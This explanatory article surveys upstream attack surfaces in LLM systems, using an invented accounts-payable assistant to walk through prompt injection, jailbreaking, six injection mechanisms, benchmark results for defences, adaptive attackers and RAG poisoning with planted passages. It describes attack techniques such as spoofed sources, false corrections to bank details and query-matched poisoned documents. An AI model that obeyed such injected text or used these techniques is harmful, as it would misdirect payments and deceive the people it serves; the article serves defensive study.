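# Upstream attack surfaces in generative AI systems: prompts, retrieval, context and tools

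## What a generative AI system reads before it answers

A generative AI system is software that uses a model to produce text, images or code on request. The models discussed here are large language models (LLMs). Before each answer, ordinary software collects text from sources such as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, company documents, notes from earlier conversations and search results, and passes it all to the model together. The context is all the text the model has available when it produces its next output, and the user's question is often a small part of it.

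An upstream input is anything that enters the context or decides what enters it. The upstream attack surface is the set of these inputs through which someone could change what the model works from. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that most weaknesses in generative AI systems are found upstream. They attribute these weaknesses to how information flows, where it came from, what the system has permission to do and what it carries over from earlier, and only partly to the model itself.

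### One request, start to finish

In this invented example, a company's accounts department has an AI assistant that can read suppliers' emails, retrieve policy documents, store staff preferences and pay invoices. Maria, who works in the department, types, "Has Harlow Paper billed us for March? If it's all in order, please pay it."

The application (ordinary code, with no AI in it) first assembles the context. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which Maria usually cannot see. Here, the model must pay only invoices that match an order and ask a person about anything above €5,000. The application also includes short descriptions of the tools, the outside functions that the model can call, which here are an email search, an order lookup and a payment function. It then adds memory, information that the system saved in an earlier session, in this case that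 Maria likes short answers and prefers payments to go out on Fridays. It also searches the policy store for passages related to her question and adds two paragraphs on payment approval. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The context also includes Maria's message.

The model's first output is a request to search the mailbox for Harlow Paper. The application runs the search, appends the email it finds and runs the model again on the longer context. The next output is a request for the matching order, and the one after that is a request for a payment. The model produces a sentence for Maria only after these steps. A system in which a model repeatedly chooses tool calls, receives the results and continues is called an agent. By the last step, the context may be several thousand words long, of which Maria wrote fifteen.

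Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a paper that sorts known attacks by how attackers build them, use a compact notation for this:

C = (s, u, d)

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is everything else: retrieved documents, tool results, web pages, replies from other agents, and the contents of memory. Developers intend the model to follow s and u and to treat d as material to work on. Tool descriptions fit this scheme badly because they usually sit beside the system prompt, although an outside firm may have written them.

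The commas in that formula exist for the developer. Before the model runs, software cuts all three parts into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds marker tokens that label each stretch as system, user or tool text, and joins everything into one sequence t₁, …, tₙ. The model then computes

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ),

a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones. The application selects a token, appends it and repeats. The formula has no separate slot for s, u or d, and the markers are just more tokens in the row. Harlow's email stands to the right of the bar along with the developer's rules, and any word of it can in principle raise or lower the probability of a payment.

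The software can also leave text out of what the model reads. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, this happens in ChatGPT when a conversation grows too long, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

### Who can write to each input

For the accounts assistant, the list of possible authors is longer than the list of people with a login.

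| Input | Part of C | Who can write or change it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | s | The developer, and anyone with access to the configuration |
| Tool descriptions | Usually beside s | The developer, or the outside firm that supplies the tool |
| Maria's message | u | Maria, and the author of anything she pastes into it |
| Policy documents | d | Every employee with editing rights to the document store |
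| Saved preferences | d | The assistant, working from earlier sessions and whatever text those contained |
| Supplier emails | d | Anyone who knows the address |
| Tool results | d | The tool's operator, and whoever entered the records it returns |
| The model's earlier outputs | d | The model, under the influence of every row above |

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the developer or the user could have written or altered. The supplier emails qualify. The policy documents do too, because a colleague can edit them, though many companies would not think of their own handbook as untrusted.

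Natanzi and Tang list several kinds of attacker. One controls only content that a system may later retrieve or summarise, such as a web page, PDF, support ticket or email. This attacker needs no account or password and never has to interact with the assistant directly. Others tamper with tools and software packages, or already work inside the organisation. An attacker can also move between these positions, starting as an ordinary user, planting text on a public page, waiting for a system to fetch it, and then using the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

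Even the user's row in the table can include text that the user did not write. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and also as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply. In one of its worked examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The bottom of the article contains a request to search the user's mail. The user may never have noticed this request, but it arrives under the user's label because labels record the channel text came through, which doesn't always show who wrote it.

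### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the instructions of its developer or user. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in other content. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, an attacker places a text x either in u or in one segment of d, and wants the response R to meet some objective O. Because the model draws its output at random from a probability distribution, the same x can work on one run and fail on the next. The attacker therefore looks for the x that makes

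Pr[R meets O]

as large as possible.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a post that did much to popularize it, reproduced an example by Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a silly phrase, which GPT-3 did. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an application fetches the text from a web page or document. This form is more worrying for the accounts assistant, because Maria has no reason to attack her own employer but a stranger might.

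Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection, and Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish them. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content the model was trained to refuse, while an injection overrides the instructions of a particular application or user. Text that gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, even though it breaks no safety rule. Damianakis and Psounis conclude from this distinction that an attack cannot be an injection, however it is worded, if there is no system prompt or user instruction to override.

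Jailbreaking and injection can coincide. Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of injection, while Damianakis and Psounis hold that neither contains the other. The second view is more useful for the accounts assistant. Paying an invoice is an ordinary act, so even a model with excellent safety training has nothing to refuse when a supplier's email steers it into paying the wrong one.

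### Instructions and data

Older software had a problem that looks similar. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a program builds a command by gluing a visitor's text into the middle of it. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then change what the command does, and this is SQL injection. The cure is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as

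`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine has already settled what the command is by the time it handles the text. Whatever the visitor typed, the engine compares it with supplier names and does nothing else with it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, warns security professionals against treating the two problems as alike. Its author, David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, had noticed people with a background in web security making that assumption. He gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval. This resembles SQL injection, in which data runs as an instruction. But a database engine treats commands and values differently,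 and a parameterised query enforces that difference, while an LLM makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

Willison (2022) had reached much the same conclusion three years earlier in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*. He knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. Filtering out known bad phrases is not very effective, because there are endless ways to say the same thing. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of just 50 tokens.

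*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that language models' difficulty in separating instructions from data comes partly from how people currently build them, not just from the nature of language models. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In a standard model, the word "pay" gets the same embedding in the developer's rules and in a supplier's email, so the model has to work out from the surrounding text whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. The models in *ASIDE* use the normal embedding, E(x), for a token x in instructions and R·E(x) for the same token in data, where R is a fixed rotation. This marks each token as instruction or data from the first layer onwards. After ordinary fine-tuning, without any examples of attacks, these models separated instructions from data markedly better than standard ones,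 and fewer injections succeeded, though some still did.

A firmer separation is therefore possible than most systems have. It is still weaker than a parameterised query, because the rotation gives the model better information but doesn't control how the model uses it. The method also assumes that the application knows in advance which text is data. That is easy enough for supplier emails. The harder problem is that Maria wants the assistant to act on some of what the email contains. For example, "Payment is due on the 30th" is an outsider's statement that should affect what the assistant does. An assistant that ignored everything in its emails would be useless, whereas a database never needs to act on the contents of its supplier field.

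David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. Harlow Paper cannot make payments from the company's account, but the assistant can, so if Harlow's email steers the assistant, Harlow can in effect make payments too. Conventional software can guard against this, for instance by checking the permissions of whoever really made the request. With an LLM that check is unreliable, because a payment request from the model carries no dependable record of whose words led to it. David C therefore advises designers to assume that confusion will sometimes happen, and to estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. If a business cannot accept the remaining risk, he thinks an LLM may be the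 wrong choice for the job.

### Levels of authority

Model vendors have responded with rules about whose text counts for how much. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has six levels:

1. Root: fixed rules that no message can override.
2. System: further rules from OpenAI, which can vary between products.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: requests from the person using it.
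5. Guideline: defaults that give way to context without anyone saying so.
6. No authority: tool results, quoted text, attached files, images and the model's own earlier messages.

Under this scheme, the developer's €5,000 limit outranks Maria's request, and an instruction in Harlow's email has no authority of its own. The model should treat that instruction as information about the email. Maria can give the email some authority by asking the assistant to follow its payment directions. Sometimes a user gives this authority implicitly. For example, OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow the instruction files in a project, since the user would plainly want that, and to ignore anything in them unrelated to the task.

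Anthropic's approach is slightly different. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three parties whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, operators (roughly, developers) and users. The model should usually trust them in that order, but the order is "not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information, so the two companies agree about Harlow's email.

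Damianakis and Psounis compiled a table of authority tiers from several vendors' documents and found that vendors disagree on how to rank the model's own earlier turns. They caution that their tiers are not a standard. Their table ranks some tool descriptions high, but it puts those that arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, in the bottom tier.

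All of these levels are conventions that a model learns in training. A payment system with a built-in limit of €5,000 rejects a €6,000 payment every time, but if the limit is only in the system prompt, the model's training just makes such a payment unlikely. OpenAI writes in a 2026 explainer that the model "is instructed to prioritize" higher-ranking instructions, which accurately implies that compliance isn't guaranteed. The *Model Spec* states that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge something similar about Claude.

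The application attaches the role labels, so Harlow cannot label its email as a message from the developer. But this does not determine how the model interprets the label, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied directly in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web text passages in five different role labels in turn, then trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell the versions apart. Because the words were identical in each version, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on the activations.

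They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With correct labels, the model's reasoning passages registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The result depended on the style of the writing, and the label made almost no difference. Tests on other models gave similar results, with text in the style of a user's request still registering mostly as a user's when it carried the tool label.

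This qualifies David C's remark that a model draws no distinction between data and instructions. Trained models form some internal estimate of who is speaking, but it relies on style, which the author of an email can choose. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it cannot show how far this applies to closed commercial models.

### Faults without an attacker

These problems can arise without anyone intending harm. Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and their catalogue includes stale documents and excessive privileges as well as poisoned files. OpenAI also warns of "malicious or accidental instructions" in pasted text, and of users who leave out a "not".

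Suppose the accounts department lowered its approval limit from €5,000 to €2,000 in January, but nobody deleted the old policy from the document store or updated the system prompt. The search returns the old version, and the assistant pays a €4,000 invoice without asking anyone, as every instruction in its context allows. Or suppose the developer let the payment function send any amount to any account, because that was quicker to set up than a list of registered suppliers. A misplaced decimal point in a legitimate invoice for €124.00 can then lead the assistant to pay €12,400. In both cases the company loses control of its money much as it would under attack, but a filter that looks for hostile text would not catch the error.

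## Instructions hidden in prompts and other text

Suppose a supplier wants the accounts assistant to end its reply to Maria with the word "pineapple". The model should ignore the request, but a bare command at the foot of the email might work. If it doesn't, the supplier can keep the request and change the text around it. PIAtlas is Damianakis and Psounis's classification of such changes.

### Six ways to get a request obeyed

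PIAtlas starts from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation and chooses a form for the response. This is a description of behaviour, and Damianakis and Psounis don't claim that the steps exist inside the network. An attacker can interfere with each step, which gives six mechanisms:

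1. Instruction manipulation works on the command itself. The email tells the assistant to add "pineapple", and perhaps that earlier instructions have lapsed.
2. Structural spoofing works on the apparent source. The supplier lays the request out like a notice from the application, as if the developer had written it.
3. Obfuscation makes the text harder to inspect. The supplier writes in Welsh, which a filter trained on English may let through and the model can still read.
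4. Social engineering supplies a reason. The email claims to come from Maria's manager, who needs the word for a survey that closes at noon.
5. Scenario framing changes the situation. The email announces a game in which every assistant signs off with a fruit.
6. Output coercion restricts the form of the answer. The email prescribes a template that ends in "pineapple" and forbids any comment outside it.

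All six exploit things developers want a model to do, such as following instructions, reading many languages, playing a role on request and keeping to a format. That makes them hard to train away without making the model less useful.

To compare the scheme with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of attack instructions released since 2022. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, and removing them left 444,498. About 94% of these come from competitions and public games in which people tried to trick a model, and some entries aren't attacks.

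The labelled part of this corpus is much smaller, at 8,663 texts. It has 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 texts from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the texts one at a time and had to quote the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on the complete set of mechanisms for 87% of those 300. No second person labelled the texts, so it's unclear how closely two human labellers would agree.

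The table gives the share of texts that use each mechanism, corrected for the labelling errors found in this check. A text can use more than one mechanism.

| Mechanism | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Structural spoofing | 33.8% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | 4.6% | 63.2% |
| Social engineering | 27.5% | 59.3% |
| Scenario framing | 13.1% | 5.3% |
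| Output coercion | 7.9% | 12.6% |

People attacking a live defence relied far more on faking the source and hiding the wording than benchmark attacks do. Researchers usually test defences on these benchmarks, but a good result is no evidence about the mechanisms a benchmark leaves out. AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated office tasks for agents, covers four of the six mechanisms, and some others cover only two. The comparison rests on a single competition, and the sample from it over-represents submissions that got as far as triggering the assistant's email function.

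### When the developer's prompt is the weak point

An attacker may not need to inject an instruction if the developer has already written one the attacker can use. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studies this with ordinary phishing emails, which aim to deceive people and contain no commands for a model.

In Litvak's test, an email agent decides, with no human check, whether to follow the link in each message. Litvak ran eleven models with ten different system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, for a total of 220,000 decisions. Half the emails were phishing, built around real malicious links, and half were legitimate.

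GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, let through under 1% of phishing emails when its system prompt described a security-first assistant, but 97% when the prompt stressed efficiency. A company that wanted a brisk assistant could write the second prompt without thinking about security.

Litvak then tried to improve the prompts by telling the models which features best separated phishing from legitimate mail. The most useful feature was whether the link's domain matched the sender's. The best of these prompts caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate emails.

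But the sender controls both sides of that comparison, so an attacker can register one domain and use it for both the address and the link. On 73 emails built this way, the prompts that relied on matching lost up to half of their detection rate. Litvak also collected longer answers in which the models explained their reasoning. In 98% of the mistaken approvals, that reasoning was consistent with treating the match as a sign of safety, as the developer had instructed. Some models that already performed well under a general safety instruction caught up to 19 percentage points less phishing with the narrow matching instruction, apparently because it displaced their broader judgement.

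The 3.8% figure also makes the matching rule look better than it would in practice. In Litvak's data, 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains, but real companies routinely link to outside services for documents and meetings. Litvak found that legitimate emails with such links can sharply increase false alarms.

The accounts assistant could easily have the same flaw. Suppose its system prompt approves a payment if the bank details on the invoice match those in the covering email. An impostor writes both, so they will always match. Comparing the invoice with details the company already holds is a real check. Litvak similarly recommends giving a model that checks for phishing outside evidence, such as the domain's age.

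### Training, marking and detecting

Developers have three main ways to make a model resist injected text directly. They can train it to rank instructions by source, mark outside text as data before the model reads it, or screen that text with a detector. (Restricting what the system is able to do is a separate approach.)

Training starts from example conversations in which a low-ranking text, such as a web page, contains an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. The developer pairs each conversation with the response the model should give, and adjusts the model's weights, but not the application, to make such responses more likely. Some methods, such as Meta-SecAlign, also include a response that follows the lower-ranking instruction and train the model to prefer the correct one.

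The trained model still has to infer the rank of each piece of text, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that it does this partly from style. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to rank instructions, but five sets of pre-written injections still succeeded against it in an average of 47% of cases in AgentDojo (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PIPETTE*). Training can also make a model overcautious. With no attack present, the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, completed 30% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

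Marking changes only the context. Spotlighting, in the version He and colleagues tested, puts delimiters around outside text. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's. Both add little overhead and work with any model. But the delimiters are ordinary text, so an attacker can imitate them. Spotlighting made almost no difference against ChatInject, an attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The attack hijacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 46.2% of cases without Spotlighting and 45.7% with it.

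A detector is usually a separate, smaller model that reads each incoming document or tool result and classifies it as safe or suspicious. The application then withholds whatever the detector flags. Detectors miss text that doesn't look like an attack. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, disclosed by researchers in 2025, the instructions in an email got past the classifier because they were worded for the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

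Correct detections have a drawback too. If the detector blocks an invoice because of one suspicious sentence, the assistant can't process the invoice and the supplier doesn't get paid. Anyone who can add a line to a document the assistant needs could use the detector to block that document.

He and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen3-4B, again with five pre-written attacks. The second column gives the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. The other two give the share in which it completed the user's task, with and without an attack.

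| Defence | Hijacked | User's task done, under attack | User's task done, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON (runs the agent a second time with the request masked) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

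Both detectors stopped most of the attacks, but the agent finished fewer of the user's tasks with them than with no defence. PromptGuard's results varied widely around its average. It stopped two of the attacks completely, but another succeeded in 31% of cases.

### Attackers who adapt

All the figures in that table come from attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can look at what failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how much this ability to adapt matters by testing twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. They included Spotlighting, sandwiching, Meta-SecAlign, PromptGuard, PIGuard and MELON.

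The attackers knew which defence they faced and could keep revising their attacks. Some were automated and used the model's gradients (which show how a small change to the input would alter the output), reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. Others were people recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

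The original evaluations tested the defences against a fixed list of attacks, and the defences did resist them. The evaluations weren't necessarily careless, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks on that list.

He and colleagues found the same gap. They used a search method from *The Attacker Moves Second* that keeps a varied population of injections and rewrites the promising ones, with up to 248 attempts per task. It hijacked gpt-oss-20b in 37 of 40 tasks (92.5%). Against Qwen3.6-27B with a training-based defence called SecOPD, pre-written attacks succeeded in 0.5% of cases on average, while the search succeeded in 30% of the same 40 tasks.

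### More attacks, weaker defence

One response is for developers to run an automated attacker against their own model, keep every injection that works and train the model on the collection. He et al. found a case where a better attacker, with a bigger collection, did not produce a stronger model.

He and colleagues compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and the one described in *PISmith* (2026). Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The attacking model earns a reward whenever the target carries out the injected task, and so becomes more likely to write similar text. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain a copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's collection of injections, tried three new attacks on both copies, and recorded each copy's worst result.

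| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken at least once | 33.4% | 68.8% |
| Working injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Retrained model hijacked, worst of three attacks | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to 11 and 19 of the 40 tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

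The test is small for the conclusion it supports. If the results are treated as two independent samples of 40, the difference between 11 and 19 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four settings and better in the fourth, but the gap was only one or two tasks in every setting except the original one. The experiment does show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger model.

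He and colleagues think that part of the reason is repetition. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can collect rewards by using the same trick on every task. Both tools encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker met the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Training a model on the resulting attacks may expose it to thousands of versions of a few tricks and leave it vulnerable to others.

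PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose, rewards new strategies instead. Besides the basic reward for success, the attacking model earns

S × (1 − E),

where S is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't, and E is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the strategies already in the collection explain it. A reworded copy of an old trick has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A working injection that uses a new trick earns close to the full amount.

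This attacker collected 8,299 working injections, more than either of the other tools. After the same kind of retraining on them, Qwen3-4B fell for injections in at most 8 of the 40 tasks. So the size of the collection did no harm in itself, and the explanation based on variety looks reasonable. It isn't proven, because the collections also differed in other ways, and another language model assigns the score E, which nobody has checked against human judgement. *AutoPI* (2026) similarly reports the diversity of attack techniques as a result in its own right.

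PIPETTE also trains the defended model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. Outside text may supply facts for that goal but can't add a new goal. This is close to what Maria needs when the assistant reads Harlow's email. Pre-written attacks hijacked the trained Qwen3-4B in 0.5% of cases, and it finished 57.9% of the user's tasks under attack, better than every row of the earlier table.

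PIPETTE's worst result against repeated search was on gpt-oss-20b, where it cut the number of hijacked tasks from 37 to 4 out of 40. However, the attackers could have been stronger. They ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, made about 250 attempts per task and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. *The Attacker Moves Second* mainly demonstrates that good results can worsen when attackers no longer have limits like these.

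### What a success rate counts

Published success rates for injection run from about 1% to over 90%, and much of the spread comes from counting different things.

Attack success rates were low in the competitions in the PIAtlas corpus. In LLMail-Inject, 1.4% of distinct submissions achieved their goal (2,027 of 148,514). In a 2024 capture-the-flag contest at the SaTML conference on machine learning security, 4.9% did (2,354 of 47,682). These rates include all of the participants' failed experiments, so they reflect how hard it is to write a working injection. A defence that only 1.4% of submissions got past could still have failed against most of the participants who kept trying.

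In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to turn industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and customs manifests, into structured reports. In each trial they either hid an instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. The instruction worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The success rate was 57.0% for instructions in the document and 73.2% for those in the prompt. Rates for individual models ranged from 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model (which the paper calls 4.6 in one place and 5 in another).

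The most successful injections were false corrections, which told the model that a piece of information was wrong and gave it another value. GPT-4o accepted these in every trial. The Claude model resisted nearly all the other injections, with success rates of 5% or less, but accepted 45% of the false corrections. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction looks like something a normal user would write.

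This is a problem for the check PIPETTE teaches. If Harlow's email contains a false "correction" to the bank details, paying the invoice still serves Maria's goal, and the model has only used outside text as a source of facts. The AgentDojo tests might not reveal this weakness, because they count an attack as successful when the agent carries out a separate task for the attacker.

Watson and colleagues judged whether an injection had succeeded by searching each output for telltale text from it. This method is quick and consistent, but it could count a model as failing when the model quoted the injection to warn the reader. Four of the five models they tested are also old or small.

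| Test | Success rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | 1.4% | Distinct submissions by all participants |
| SaTML contest, 2024 | 4.9% | Distinct submissions by all participants |
| Watson and colleagues | 10.7% to 89.7%, by model | Single trials, judged by telltale text |
| He and colleagues, pre-written attacks on gpt-oss-20b | 47% | Combinations of task and attack, one try each |
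| He and colleagues, repeated search on gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | Tasks broken at least once in up to 248 tries |

The last two rows concern the same model, although the 40 tasks in the bottom row are a harder selection. Damianakis and Psounis make the same distinction in early experiments on newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They report a "high" share of tasks broken at least once, but have not yet published figures. They also cite a large public competition from 2026 as evidence that a model's vulnerability depends more on its family and training than on its capability, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

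### A hundred attempts

The step from one attempt to many has a simple formula. If an injection works with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 10 attempts it is just under 10%, and for 250 it is about 92%. A supplier can send a hundred emails for almost nothing, so an assistant that resists 99% of injections could still be too risky to trust with a bank account.

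Attempts on the same system are rarely independent. The model samples its output afresh each time, but the model itself, the system prompt and the task stay fixed, and they decide much of the result. Suppose a supplier attacks many companies' assistants and 1% of attempts succeed overall. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding against any assistant, a hundred attempts on each will compromise about 63% of them. If one assistant in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, a hundred attempts on each will compromise only 1%.

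The results of He and colleagues on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B suggest something between these extremes. With up to 248 attempts per task, the search broke 7 of 40 tasks, or 17.5%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, it would have broken about 92% of them. Yet single pre-written attacks succeeded in 13.5% of cases on a larger set of tasks. The attacks and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with some tasks being easy to hijack and others being secure against nearly everything this attacker could write.

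Learning, by contrast, makes the formula's answer too low. An attacker who can see the results will drop what fails and build on what nearly worked, so p rises from one attempt to the next. A rate measured with pre-written attacks therefore can't simply be used as p.

The defender can also limit n, the number of attempts. After ten strange emails from one supplier, someone in the accounts department may block the sender. Limiting attempts is much harder if the attacker puts the text on a public web page that thousands of assistants read, because each company sees only its own few attempts.

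## How retrieval lets outside documents into the answer

When Maria asked about Harlow's invoice, the application added two paragraphs on payment approval from the company's policy store. Software chose them automatically by comparing lists of numbers, which don't indicate who wrote a paragraph or whether it still applies.

### From document to context

Most of the work in retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. The system first collects documents into a store from sources such as shared folders, a company wiki or the web. Anyone who can save a file to one of these sources can add to the store. Collection can also remove much of the information a person would use to judge a document, such as which folder it came from, who approved it, or whether it was only a draft.

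The software then splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because the later steps work badly on long texts. The developer sets the length, but a document's author can influence the splits too, since many splitters cut at headings and paragraph breaks. A passage from page nine lacks the title, date and definitions from page one unless the developer copies them onto every passage.

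Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. (Here one vector represents a whole passage, unlike the embeddings in *ASIDE*, which each represented a single token.) The vector depends only on the words, so a sentence gets the same vector whether the finance director or a stranger wrote it, and whoever writes a passage controls its vector.

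The application stores the vectors in an index, which lets it find nearby vectors quickly. It can store labels with them, such as the source, the date and the people allowed to read the passage, but only if the developer has set this up. The index holds a copy of each passage, so if someone corrects a policy, the old passage stays in the index until the software processes the document again.

When Maria asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector as well. The system then scores passages against it, usually by cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p,

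sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions matter and the score lies between −1 and 1. For instance, q = (0.6, 0.8) and p = (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Some systems skip the division by scaling every vector to length 1 in advance, as *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) assumes.

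Maria's wording affects the scores. In an agent, the model often writes the search query, so anything in its context can affect the scores too. The score measures similarity, which has little to do with truth. For example, "we pay after 30 days" and "we pay after 7 days" are about equally similar to a question about payment times.

Finally, the application places the k highest-scoring passages in the context, where k is a small number that the developer chooses. It leaves out all lower-ranked passages and usually the scores too. The model therefore cannot detect when the passage ranked k + 1 contradicts the ones it received.

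### Two conditions for a planted passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) names two conditions that an attacker who can add text to the store must meet. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the planted passage among the top k results, and the generation condition is that the passage then leads the model to the attacker's answer.

Suppose the company's store also includes documents that suppliers send, and Maria asks, "How soon do we pay paper suppliers?" A supplier that wants to be paid early has added a passage to the store. The scores below are invented, and k = 3.

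| Passage | Score | Rank before planting | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to register a new paper supplier | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Why the company chose its current paper suppliers | 0.78 | 2 | 3 |
| "We pay all suppliers 30 days after the invoice date." | 0.74 | 3 | 4 (left out) |
| Paper recycling in the office | 0.35 | 4 | 5 (left out) |
| Planted: "The company pays paper suppliers within 7 days." | 0.91 | – | 1 |

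Any score above 0.74 would have put the planted passage in the context. The correct passage was only just in the top three, because it is about suppliers in general and never mentions paper. The planted passage replaces it, and the other two don't say when anyone gets paid, so the context contains only the planted answer and nothing that contradicts it. With k = 4, both answers would have been in the context, and the supplier would have had to make its version more convincing than the correct one.

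### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such an attack on a large scale. Their attacker could not see the store or send queries to the retriever or the language model. For each of 100 factual questions, they planted five short texts in a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Writing to such a store is also realistic. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

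Each planted text had one part that matched the question and another that stated the false answer. Tests of other kinds of planted text in the same store show why both parts were necessary.

| What the attacker planted | Share of the top five that was planted | Questions with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
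| Text matching the question, plus the false statement | 96% | 97% |

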